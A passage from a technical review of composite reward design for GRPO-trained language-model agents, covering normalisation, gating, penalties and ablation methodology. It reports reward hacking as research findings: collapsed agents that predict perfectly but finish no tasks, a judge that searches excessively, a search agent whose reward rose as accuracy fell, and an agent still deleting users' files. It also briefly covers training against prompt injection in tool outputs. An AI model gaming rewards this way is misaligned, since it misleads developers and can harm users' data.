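*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) measured the effect on agents in ALFWorld, the same simulation of household chores. At each step the agent predicted a few features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program checked the prediction. The agent earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step. Over an episode these changes add up to the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, so the agent could earn at most 0.1 in total for its predictions, compared with 10 for completing the chore.

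Every run that kept this reward under standard GRPO normalisation collapsed on ALFWorld, with models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The collapsed agents predicted their observations perfectly, used all 50 steps and completed nothing. Cutting the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 didn't help. Success ended at 0 or 1% each time, and the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9. (They can exceed 1.73 because the training code compared up to 200 individual steps at once, not four whole rollouts.)

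Wang then tried several changes on the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Task success |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, leaving out groups where every rollout failed | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward, normalised separately from the outcome | 31.2% |
| Prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% |

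Skipping the division prevented the collapse, which is strong evidence that normalisation caused it. The prediction reward still added nothing. Most of these rows come from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little. The fall from about 50% to 1% is much too large to be noise.

Phasing the reward out early in training also prevented the collapse, with a success rate of 40.1%, but a slower phase-out came too late to prevent it. Once an agent had collapsed, neither removing the reward nor changing the normalisation restored its performance, because it had no successes to reinforce.

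### Changing the weights in a sum

Written weights still matter in groups where several components vary. Qian and colleagues tested this with their tool-use reward, which adds a format score to a correctness score. The table shows how many points each score can vary by under four weighting schemes, and the resulting accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard:

| Scheme | Format | Correctness | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B |
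|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 6 | 46.20% | 52.98% | 44.10% |
| Equal maximum | 1 | 2 | 39.47% | 51.76% | 42.47% |
| Abrupt switch after 30 steps | 1, then 0.5 | 2, then 6 | 38.85% | 50.66% | 41.33% |
| Gradual change | 4, falling to 2 | 4, rising to 6 | 45.71% | 53.81% | 46.85% |

Capping the correctness reward at the format reward's maximum lowered the smallest model's score by 6.7 points and the other two models' scores by less than 2. Switching the weights abruptly hurt all three models, while changing them gradually helped two and slightly hurt the third. Qian and colleagues conclude that reward weights should shift smoothly from the easier goal to the harder one.

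That may be right, but the two schedules differ in more than smoothness. The gradual schedule starts with equal weights for format and correctness, and its final format weight is four times that of the abrupt schedule. A fair test of smoothness would give both schedules the same starting and final weights. The finding that correctness should be able to change the total reward more than format can is more dependable, but it still rests on one reported score per model, and the effect is large in only one model.

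### Normalising each component separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalising each component within the group before adding them up:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

The training code then normalises these sums again across the whole batch, so the advantages don't grow as developers add components. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

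Their simplest example has two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards. In one group, the first rollout earns neither reward and the second earns one of them. In another group, the second rollout earns both. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups, because it divides by a spread that is twice as large when the second rollout earns both rewards. GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first group but −1.41 and 1.41 in the other, so meeting two requirements counts for twice as much as meeting one. (The paper computes the standard deviation over one fewer than the number of rollouts. Averaging over all of them would give 1 and 2.)

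GDPO also gives more credit for requirements that fewer rollouts meet. Suppose one of four rollouts passes only the test, two have only the right format, and the fourth meets neither requirement. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.58, because their totals are equal. GDPO gives 0.73 to the rollout that passed the test, 0.42 to each of the two with the right format, and −1.58 to the fourth.

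However, GDPO can't separate every tie. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three rollouts have equal totals, but two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. With equal weights, each rollout's two normalised scores cancel exactly, so all three advantages are zero, as under GRPO, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO makes them non-zero.

They tested GDPO on the tool-use data and rewards of Qian and colleagues, averaging over five runs:

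| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, untrained | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| Qwen 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen 3B, untrained | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| Qwen 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| Qwen 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO's gains are modest but appear in both models and both measures. The GRPO scores are far below those that Qian and colleagues report for the same recipe (30.18% against 46.20% for the smaller model), so only comparisons within each paper are reliable.

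GDPO gives format and correctness equal weight after normalising them, yet accuracy rose. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that nearly equal weights hurt under GRPO. One possible explanation is that GDPO preserves small differences in correctness in groups where format also varies, but neither paper tests this.

### What an added component costs

Liu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code, first with two rewards and then with three. The first two paid for the share of tests passed and for a short response that passed every test. The third paid 1 point for code that ran without crashing or failing to compile. Averaged over their four benchmarks, the results are:

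| Training | Tests passed | Code with errors | Responses over the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, two rewards | 60.9% | 21.0% | 12.3% |
| GRPO, three rewards | 61.9% | 14.2% | 15.5% |
| GDPO, two rewards | 63.4% | 19.6% | 12.1% |
| GDPO, three rewards | 62.0% | 12.8% | 12.1% |

The added reward reduced errors by about a third with either method. Under GDPO, however, the model passed slightly fewer tests, which erased GDPO's lead over GRPO on that measure. Equal weights may explain this drop, since each new component reduces the others' share of the update. A developer who cares mainly about passing tests should therefore give the test reward a larger weight as the number of components grows.

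### Rare penalties

Separate normalisation creates a problem for action penalties, which often apply to only one rollout in a group. If one rollout in eight incurs a penalty, its normalised penalty score is −2.65 and each of the others gets 0.38, whether the penalty was 0.01 or 10. In a group of 16, the penalised rollout's score is −3.87. If half the group incurs the penalty, each of those rollouts gets only −1.

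Suppose four of eight attempts fix a bug, and one of those four incurs a penalty of 0.01 for an unnecessary command. The advantages before batch normalisation are:

| Attempt | GRPO | GDPO, equal weights | GDPO, penalty weight of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the penalty | 0.98 | −1.65 | 0.74 |
| Success without it | 1.00 | 1.38 | 1.04 |
| Failure without it | −1.00 | −0.62 | −0.96 |

With equal weights, GDPO scores a working fix with one unnecessary command below a failure. Making the penalty smaller before normalisation has no effect, so the developer has to apply the weight afterwards, as in the last column. In this group, any weight below 0.66 keeps the penalised success above the failures. If the command wipes a user's directory, the developer may prefer a higher weight, so that a harmless failure scores above the destructive success.

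A weight applied after normalisation doesn't make a bad component safe. In Wang's experiment with separate normalisation, the prediction reward had a weight of 0.1 and the agent still ended well below the baseline. A judge's errors also do more harm, since a single false alarm in a group of eight gives that rollout the full −2.65 before weighting. Li and Shi's method of separate channels for penalties and outcomes therefore depends on rules that rarely misfire.

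### Leaving out the standard deviation

A simpler change is to subtract the group's mean and skip the division. In Wang's experiment this restored the agent's performance, but in the GDPO tests it left the model unable to produce the required format.

The two results are compatible, because skipping the division restores the effect of the written weights across groups. Wang's prediction reward was harmful, so reducing it to its written size solved the problem. In the tool-use reward, format can vary by only 1 point and correctness by 6, but the model still had to learn the format. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability, but a format weight that was too small could also explain it. Training with a larger format weight would be an easy test.

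The mathematical arguments are also mixed. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of agents, proves that dividing by the standard deviation makes updates noisier on tasks where rewards barely differ. Its lower bound on the squared error doubles when the variance of the reward halves. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a step size that adapts to each task. That analysis covers a single right-or-wrong reward, where a small spread means that the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails. In a composite reward, a small spread can also mean that only a minor component varies, which is no good reason to take a larger step.

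Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, propose a different divisor:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_l \rho_{kl}}}$$

Here $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between components $k$ and $l$ within the group, which equals 1 when $k = l$. The sum skips components that don't vary. The divisor is 1 if only one component varies, about 1.41 if two vary independently, and 2 if two always rise and fall together. In the example of the four failures, the well-formed one now gets an advantage of 0.075, while a lone success on another task gets 0.75, which restores the written ratio of 1 to 10.

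The formula produces enormous advantages when two components of unequal size are exactly opposed within a group. The correlations then add up to zero while the total reward still varies, so only a tiny constant in the divisor prevents division by zero. An implementation would need a sensible lower limit on the divisor.

The coding tests in *CorrGRPO* also provide a separate check on GDPO, with seven reward components and four sizes of Qwen model. The table gives the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks:

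| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5B | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3B | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7B | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other at the three smaller model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest, so its advantage seems to depend on the model, the task and the rewards. CorrGRPO did best at every size, but its developers ran the comparison.

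Hu and colleagues also trained agents with one reward for completing the user's task and another for resisting malicious instructions in tool outputs. On a separate benchmark, GRPO cut a 7-billion-parameter model's success on tasks without attacks from 64.75% to 30.00%, while CorrGRPO left it at 59.75%. On another benchmark, attacks succeeded 13.53% of the time after GRPO and 6.17% after CorrGRPO. CorrGRPO's advantage over GRPO in usefulness was smaller for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models, and these agent tests didn't include GDPO.

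*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes a more basic criticism, which applies to all of these methods. It points out that GDPO still combines the components before updating the policy, so conflicting rewards can interfere with each other in the same update. For example, if a task reward favours a risky command and a safety reward discourages it, changing the divisor doesn't resolve the conflict.

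### Paying for a component only when the answer is right

Gating can work where a lower weight doesn't. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Being brief is much easier than being correct. They varied the weight of the length reward, then repeated the tests while paying it only for correct answers. The table shows averages over five benchmarks:

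| Length reward paid for | Weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO too long | GDPO accuracy | GDPO too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer | 1 | 68.3% | 0.9% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| Any answer | 0.5 | 68.7% | 0.9% | 68.6% | 0.5% |
| Any answer | 0.25 | 68.8% | 2.1% | 69.3% | 1.6% |
| Correct answers only | 1 | 68.3% | 10.7% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| Correct answers only | 0.5 | 70.4% | 17.1% | 70.8% | 12.3% |
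| Correct answers only | 0.25 | 70.6% | 20.2% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

Halving the weight of the ungated reward had almost no effect. With the gate in place, lowering the weight steadily relaxed the length limit, and accuracy rose by up to about 2 points. GDPO benefited from the gate even at full weight, but GRPO benefited only when the weight was also lowered.

Without the gate, a short wrong answer gets as much reward as a long correct one. When every answer to a hard problem is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO trains the model to write shorter answers at full strength, whatever the weight on the length reward. With the gate, they all score zero, so the length reward has no effect on problems the model can't solve.

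Some of the accuracy gain may come from letting the model write longer answers. The untrained model exceeded the length limit 54.2% of the time, and every gated run produced more long responses than the ungated run with the same weight. In this experiment, gating gave developers better control over the trade-off between accuracy and length but didn't remove it.

*OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer case of reward hacking without a gate. The paper's 7-billion-parameter judge compares two long answers and can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature for evidence. In training, it earned 1 point for picking the better answer and, only when it did so, a further 0.5 for using the right search tool.

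When Hu and colleagues removed the condition, the judge searched far too much, both in training and afterwards. A wrong judgement with the right tool still earned a reward, so the judge was rewarded for searching even when it didn't improve the verdict. When they removed the tool reward, the judge stopped searching and guessed, and its performance dropped noticeably. Doubling the gated tool reward made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. In this study, whether the tool reward had a gate mattered more than its size. But they report no accuracy for the ungated version, so the harm to its judgements is unknown.

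A gate can depend on something other than correctness. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, trained models to caption images and rewarded good writing only if the caption's length was within a set range of a reference caption's. They chose this over a penalty that grows steadily with the difference in length, which can discourage the model from trying different lengths early in training.

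The drawback of gates is that they remove differences in reward between failures. If a model rarely solves a task, it almost never receives a format reward gated on correctness, so it gets little help in learning to make valid tool calls. Gating an action penalty on success would be worse, since an agent could delete files without penalty whenever it failed the task. Gating suits components that have no value without a correct result, such as brevity or a well-chosen search. The reward should count prerequisites, such as valid calls, and harms, such as deleted directories, whatever the outcome.

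### Multiplying instead of adding

Multiplying several scores makes each one a gate on the others. Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as an assistant for financial advisers, with access to systems such as portfolio records and market data. The reward adds four components, for format, correctness, efficiency and compliance with regulations. Only the correctness component is a product:

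$$R_{\text{correct}} = S_{\text{name}} \times S_{\text{coverage}} \times S_{\text{arguments}}$$

The name score is 0 if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist and 1 otherwise. The coverage score is the share of the required tools that the agent called, and the argument score measures the accuracy of its arguments in a sandbox. If the agent calls every required tool with 90% accurate arguments but also invents one tool, the product of the three scores is 0. A plain average would be 0.63, so training could reinforce the invented call.

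On 500 queries from the company's advisers, the results were:

| Training | Tool errors | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 38% | 68% |
| Then GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward | 21% | 82% |
| Then GRPO with the correctness scores added | 22% | 80% |
| Then GRPO with the correctness scores multiplied | 15% | 88% |
| The multiplied version, then preference training | 14% | 91% |

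Multiplying the scores reduced tool errors by 7 percentage points compared with adding them. Adding them did no better than the pass-or-fail reward, which seems to conflict with Qian and colleagues' finding that added partial credit helps. The financial model's starting point may explain the difference, because it had already been trained on 4,200 demonstrations and 45% of its rollouts earned a non-zero product when GRPO began. For a model that almost never names the right tool, the product would nearly always be zero and most groups would provide no learning signal. The company's test set is private and the paper doesn't report variation between training runs, so the 7-point gap needs replication.

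The paper's headline deployment gains are larger, but they reflect much more than the reward. Task completion rose from 62% to 91% and regulatory violations fell from 12% to 0.8% compared with the company's previous system, a chain of separate models. The new system is a single agent trained first on demonstrations, then with GRPO, and then on 2,038 pairs of better and worse answers labelled by compliance officers. Adding failures from live use to the training data raised completion from 88% at launch to 91% three months later. Judging by the test above, multiplying the scores accounts for at most 8 points of the 29-point improvement in completion.

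### When a penalty is too large

The compliance component in ToolRLA subtracts 10 points for a violation, while the other three components add up to at most 3. An otherwise perfect answer that breaks a regulation therefore scores −7, below any compliant answer. Liu reports that a penalty of 5 was too small and that 20 brought no further gain.

Normalisation offers a likely explanation for the second observation. Suppose that in a group of eight, three good answers score 3, four mediocre ones score 1, and one would score 3 but breaks a regulation:

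| Penalty | Advantage of the violation | Good answers | Mediocre answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.14 | 1.03 | −0.24 |
| 10 | −2.52 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 20 | −2.62 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

The violation's advantage can't fall below −2.65, so doubling the penalty from 10 to 20 hardly changes it. Doubling the penalty does shrink the gap in advantage between good and mediocre answers, from 0.65 to 0.32, and gives the mediocre answers a larger positive advantage. A very large penalty weakens the agent's incentive to do the task well in every group that contains a violation. Under GRPO, a developer gains little by raising a penalty far beyond the level that ranks violations last.

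### Adjusting the weight during training

Instead of choosing a penalty's weight, a developer can set an acceptable violation rate and let the training code find the weight. If $v$ is the measured violation rate, $d$ the limit and $\eta$ a small step size, the code repeatedly updates the weight λ as follows:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(v - d))$$

The weight λ, a Lagrange multiplier, rises while violations exceed the limit and falls once they drop below it. *CorrGRPO* (Hu et al.) cites Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that uses such multipliers to make a model as helpful as possible within safety limits. Safe RLHF was designed for chat models, so it doesn't show how well the approach works for agents that use tools.

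For an agent trained with GRPO, normalisation would make this update less effective. In a group where every attempt fails and only the penalty varies, changing λ has no effect, and in other groups the effect levels off as λ grows. The code could then keep raising λ without reducing violations. Normalising the penalty separately and multiplying it by λ afterwards would avoid this.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) normalises two sets of rewards separately, then weights them on a fixed schedule that gradually shifts weight from one set to the other. Its models answered questions about images 2% more accurately on average with GDPO than with GRPO, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule.

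Another problem with an adaptive penalty is that λ rises fastest early in training, when violations are usually most frequent and the agent is most likely to fall into the inaction trap. A developer could cap λ below the agent's current success rate divided by its violations per attempt, and raise the cap as the agent improves.

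## Measuring what each component contributes

An agent's improvement after training on a composite reward doesn't by itself show which component was responsible. To find out, a developer has to run an ablation, which means training the same starting model again with a changed reward and comparing the two agents. There are several ways to design an ablation, and the choice can change whether a component appears to help or hurt.

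### Removing a component or adding one

The most common design removes one component from the full reward and leaves the rest alone. *AblateCell* (2026), which describes a system that runs ablations automatically on biology software, defines the effect of component $c_i$ as

$$\Delta_i = f(C) - f(C \setminus \{c_i\})$$

where $C$ is the full set of components and $f$ is a performance score. The opposite design starts from the outcome reward alone and adds one component.

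Here is an invented example. A developer trains a coding agent with four different rewards and measures how many bugs each version fixes:

| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 40% |
| Outcome and format | 52% |
| Outcome and penalty | 36% |
| Outcome, format and penalty | 54% |

Removing the penalty from the full reward lowers success from 54% to 52%, so the penalty contributes +2 percentage points when measured by removal. Adding it to the outcome reward lowers success from 40% to 36%, a contribution of −4 points. The format reward contributes 18 points when measured by removal and 12 when measured by addition.

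Both calculations are correct, because the penalty's effect depends on whether the format reward is present. This may be because an agent whose tool calls often fail reacts to a penalty by making fewer of them. A developer needs the first number to decide whether to drop the penalty from the full reward, and the second to decide what to add to an outcome reward alone.

Neither design shows whether a component has the right weight. A developer can check this by training at several weights, as Jin and colleagues did with their format reward. *IG-Search* (2026) rewarded an agent for each search according to how much the search helped, and scaled down the negative rewards. With the negative rewards at full strength, the agent began to avoid searching, and average exact match fell from 0.430 to 0.391, the largest drop in the paper's ablations. Testing the negative rewards only at their chosen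 weight and at zero would have missed this effect.

A sweep should also track metrics other than accuracy. In *Search-G1* (2026), another study of search agents, one setting of a reward coefficient raised exact match but also made the agent search more. Whether that setting is better depends on how much each search costs.

### Testing every combination

A full factorial design trains an agent on every combination of the optional components. Two components give the four rewards in the table, and four components give 16. The extra runs let a developer calculate how much the effect of one component depends on another. In the invented example, the penalty adds 2 points with the format reward and subtracts 4 without it, a difference of 6 points.

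The Shapley value condenses a factorial experiment into one number per component. It comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. To calculate it for a reward, imagine adding the components to the outcome reward one at a time, record how much each one changes success when it arrives, and average over all possible orders. For a set $N$ of $n$ optional components,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

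where $v(S)$ is the success rate after training on the outcome reward plus the components in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the components in $S$ come before component $i$. With two components there are only two orders, so the Shapley value is the average of the other two measures:

| Component | By removal | By addition | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | +18 | +12 | +15 |
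| Penalty | +2 | −4 | −1 |

The Shapley values add up to 14 points, which is the whole gain from 40% to 54%. The removal figures add up to 20 and the addition figures to 8, so neither set divides the gain correctly.

The outcome reward should stay in every variant. Li and Shi's theorem prover collapsed whenever it was trained on a penalty alone. Including such runs would make the penalty look disastrous, even though nobody would use it without an outcome reward.

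A real example comes from the flexible tool-use reward of Choi and colleagues, which adds credits for valid calls and for using the teacher model's tools to the correctness reward. Their main ablation covers three of the four combinations, and their tests of different weights supply the fourth. On questions that require retrieval, the scores were:

| Reward | Retrieval score |
|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 18.22 |
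| Correct answer and valid calls | 8.61 |
| Correct answer and same tools | 18.62 |
| All three | 21.08 |

Adding the reward for valid calls by itself lowers the score by 9.6 points, but removing it from the full reward also lowers the score, by 2.5 points. By itself, this reward doesn't stop the model from avoiding tools, but it helps once another component rewards tool use. A developer might drop it because its Shapley value is −3.6, even though the full reward works better with it. The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit for a finished result, but the effect of removing a component is a better guide to whether to keep it.

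### Judging a penalty by the harm it prevents

All of these figures measure task success, but an action penalty is meant to reduce harm. A developer therefore also needs to measure how the penalty affects harmful acts, including those its rule doesn't name.

Suppose the penalty in the invented example applies to a list of forbidden deletion commands. The developer also checks for lost files by comparing snapshots of each container. The results for 100 attempts might be:

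| Measure | Outcome and format | With the penalty added |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden commands | 30 | 2 |
| Attempts that lost a file the user needed | 34 | 25 |

The agent has almost stopped using the forbidden commands, but it still loses files in a quarter of its attempts. A developer who counted only rule violations would think the problem was nearly solved.

Li and Shi run into a similar difficulty with their bug-fixing agent, which took more productive actions partly because the reward gave credits for them. The reward also penalized repeated errors and untested edits, so the fall in those isn't independent evidence of improvement, though Li and Shi present it as such because the credits didn't cover them. A better check would be something that neither the credits nor the penalties covered, such as whether the edits broke working features. The agent fixed no bugs under either reward,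 so its success rate couldn't distinguish the two.

### What else changes along with the reward

Under GRPO, removing one reward component in an ablation also changes the influence of those that remain. Suppose all four attempts in a group fail. Two are well-formed and each earn a format reward of 0.5, but one of them also incurs a penalty of 0.1, so the rewards are 0.5, 0.4, 0 and 0. The first two attempts differ only in the penalty, and their advantages differ by 0.44. Without the format reward, the rewards are 0, −0.1, 0 and 0, and the advantages of the same two attempts differ by 2.31.

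In this group, removing the format reward makes the penalty five times as strong. If the new agent does worse, the cause could be the missing format reward or the stronger penalty. GDPO has a related problem, because its final normalisation across the batch gives each remaining component a larger share of the update when one is removed.

One way to separate the two effects is to shuffle a component's scores among the rollouts in a group instead of removing them. The component still adds about as much variation, but its scores are no longer related to the rollouts they are assigned to. *Search-G1* tried this with its estimates of whether the agent had needed to search, and performance fell. Shuffled scores also add random noise to the update, so a fair test includes both a run with shuffled scores and a run without the component.

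Tuning is another common source of bias, because researchers usually adjust the learning rate, the weights and the length of training until the full reward works well, then reuse those settings for the ablations. *From Search to Signal* (2026), which trains a model to write heuristics for the travelling salesman problem, is unusually open about this. Its full reward had a better average than all four variants over seven runs, but the paper calls the comparison exploratory because the reward was chosen using results on the same problem. Giving every variant the same tuning budget would be fairer, but Choi and colleagues found that even a full search over the weights of one reward took too much compute. A less demanding compromise is to tune only the learning rate for each variant and test all of them on tasks that played no part in the design.

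Total reward is not useful for comparing variants. If a developer adds a format bonus of 0.2 and every rollout earns it, the average reward rises by 0.2 even if the agent has not improved. The outcome reward can also mislead, even when the developer leaves it unchanged. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checks. In one of them, unit tests that accepted some wrong programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed. Developers should therefore run the same held-out tests on every variant and score each component separately, including components the variant was not trained on.

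### Gains from a reward that means nothing

Reinforcement learning sometimes improves a model even when the reward contains no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with a series of progressively worse rewards. The model initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard test, and every reward raised its score:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
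|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A specific wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A researcher who had compared only the trained and untrained models would have attributed a 13.8-point gain to the format reward, even though random rewards produced a larger gain.

The rewards worked by making the model write Python code more often, a habit it already had. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in over 90% of its answers.

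Random rewards can have this effect because GRPO limits how far one step can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't reach the upper limit of 1.02, so the upper limit never stops it from rising, but the lower limit of 0.68 can stop it from falling. Random rewards therefore tend to make common tokens more common. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, accuracy no longer improved consistently, rising in some runs and falling in others.

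They also tested the habit's role by giving the format reward only to answers that contained no Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the reward for correct answers still helped. A developer who suspects that another component works only by encouraging some habit can likewise block the habit and see how much of the gain remains.

The effect depends heavily on the model. Spurious rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes hurt them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not a Llama model. It attributes these unreliable results to contamination, meaning that the model had already been trained on the test problems. It points out that the usual prompt format understates the untrained Qwen model's ability, which inflates the gain from any training. Chandak, Goel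 and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the untrained model is given a good prompt.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the limit on updates mainly affects how varied the model's output is and supplies no useful signal about answers. In the paper's view, its training problems didn't overlap with Qwen's training data, but Qwen could still have seen the test problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of the same OLMo model, one from the end of pre-training and one from slightly later, on identical stored rollouts with identical random rewards. The checkpoints responded differently, so the model's own state matters as well as the rollouts.

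These experiments concern mathematics, but the same problem could affect the agent studies in earlier sections, many of which used Qwen2.5 models. A developer can check for it by adding a control that gives random rewards at the same rate as the real component. If the component doesn't beat this control, its scores probably aren't the reason for the gain. Repeating the main comparison on a second model family is also worthwhile, since a gain that appears only on Qwen may be due more to the model than to the reward.

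### How much results vary between runs

Two runs with identical settings can end very differently, because the model samples its attempts at random and early differences can grow. In Li and Shi's pilot, progress credit seemed to speed up theorem proving 2.4-fold, but a rerun reversed the result. They explain that the software generating the rollouts had no fixed random seed, and that large models of the type they used tended to end training in one of two very different states.

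The speed-up for the 4-billion-parameter model was about 1.6-fold over five runs per method. The difference is about six times its standard error (the typical size of the random error in an estimate), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The outcome-only average leaves out a run that diverged, which makes that method look slightly better than it was.

Collapses make small experiments especially unreliable. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs against a pass-or-fail judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. If a developer trained two equally good variants once each under these conditions, only one would collapse about half the time, and the developer would see a large difference between them that was due to chance. Reporting the number of collapsed runs separately helps. Using medians also helps, and Liu and colleagues plot them over five runs in their study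 of GDPO.

Hochlehnert and colleagues' *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which Li and Shi cite for the high variation between seeds, raised this concern early. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, turns it into a budget. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each variant needs about

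$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same variant. Verma measured a σ of about 5 percentage points. The table also shows a more stable set-up:

| True difference | Runs per variant if σ is 5 points | Runs per variant if σ is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 3 |
| 3 points | 44 | 7 |
| 2 points | 99 | 16 |

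Few of the ablations in earlier sections come close to these numbers, so many of their differences of 2 or 3 points could be noise. In the invented example, with five runs per variant and a σ of 5 points, the removal and addition figures have a standard error of 3.2 points. The Shapley value has a smaller standard error, 2.2 points, because it uses all 20 runs, while a removal figure uses only 10. The format reward's value would differ reliably from zero on every measure, but none of the penalty's values (+2, −4 and −1) would.

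Using the same seeds for every variant can help because it lets the developer compare runs in pairs. *From Search to Signal* did this with seven seeds, and its full reward beat each of two variants in six of seven pairs. If the rewards were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur one time in eight. For a third variant, which left out one part of the reward, the average difference was 0.189%, and the interval around it included zero. *IG-Search* reports a 0.2-point difference between two versions that should have been equivalent and attributes it to variation between seeds.

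Choi and colleagues' study shows that larger differences can also reverse. In their ablation, adding strict matching to the reward for correct answers lowered the retrieval score from 18.22 to 15.61. In their main results, which compare the same two rewards on the same model, strict matching raised the score from 18.89 to 19.10. The main results are averages over ten runs, while the ablation gives no measure of spread. The reversal also casts doubt on the smaller differences in the four-way comparison above, though the drop to 8.61 is probably too large to be noise.

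The limited number of test questions adds another source of error. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points with 36 questions and about 4.4 points with 500. Verma considers 500 enough to distinguish two models that differ by 5 points, which is a little optimistic because the margin on the difference is 6.2 points if each model answers a different set of 500 questions. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one usually reduces that margin.

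### What each part of Li and Shi's method adds

Li and Shi took their own method apart on the chained file operations:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Merge the per-action rewards into one total | About twice as many attempts to reach the target |
| Remove the fulfilment credit | More dead updates and lower final success |
| Never phase out the penalties and credits | Lower final success, with long, over-careful rollouts |
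| Add a small cost for every step | Worse results |

Applying rewards to individual actions mainly makes learning faster, while phasing those rewards out protects the final success rate. A developer who looked only at the final score would miss most of the gain in learning speed, and stopping training early would hide the benefit of phasing the rewards out.

The results also depend on the task. In theorem proving, phasing out the progress credit brought no benefit. The model needed 5.3 iterations to reach the target with the phase-out, over three runs, and 4.4 without it. Li and Shi regard this difference as noise, but it is large enough that the phase-out may have slowed learning slightly. The phase-out was less necessary here because progress credit, unlike credit for good habits, doesn't steer the model away from finishing the task.

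In Li and Shi's tests on simulated administration and customer-service tasks, the unreliable version of the method lacked both the fulfilment credit and the demonstrations, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Testing the method with each component but not the other would complete the factorial design.

### A search agent with five components

Verma's book describes in detail an ablation that went only partly as planned. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with a search tool. Its reward added a score for overlap with the correct answer and a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text, and subtracted penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed calls.

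By around step 1,000, the total reward had climbed to about 0.50, but the rate of exact matches on held-out questions had dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent was drawing heavily on the retrieved text, which earned the bonus whether or not its answers were correct. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting off long answers and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

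Verma then multiplied the four secondary components by a gate that depends on the overlap score $F_1$:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,(\text{support} - \text{penalties}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an overlap of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A completely wrong answer therefore no longer earns the bonus for using retrieved text, but it also no longer incurs the penalties. Gating only the bonus would keep the penalties in place.

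These are the ablations of the gated reward:

| Change | Result |
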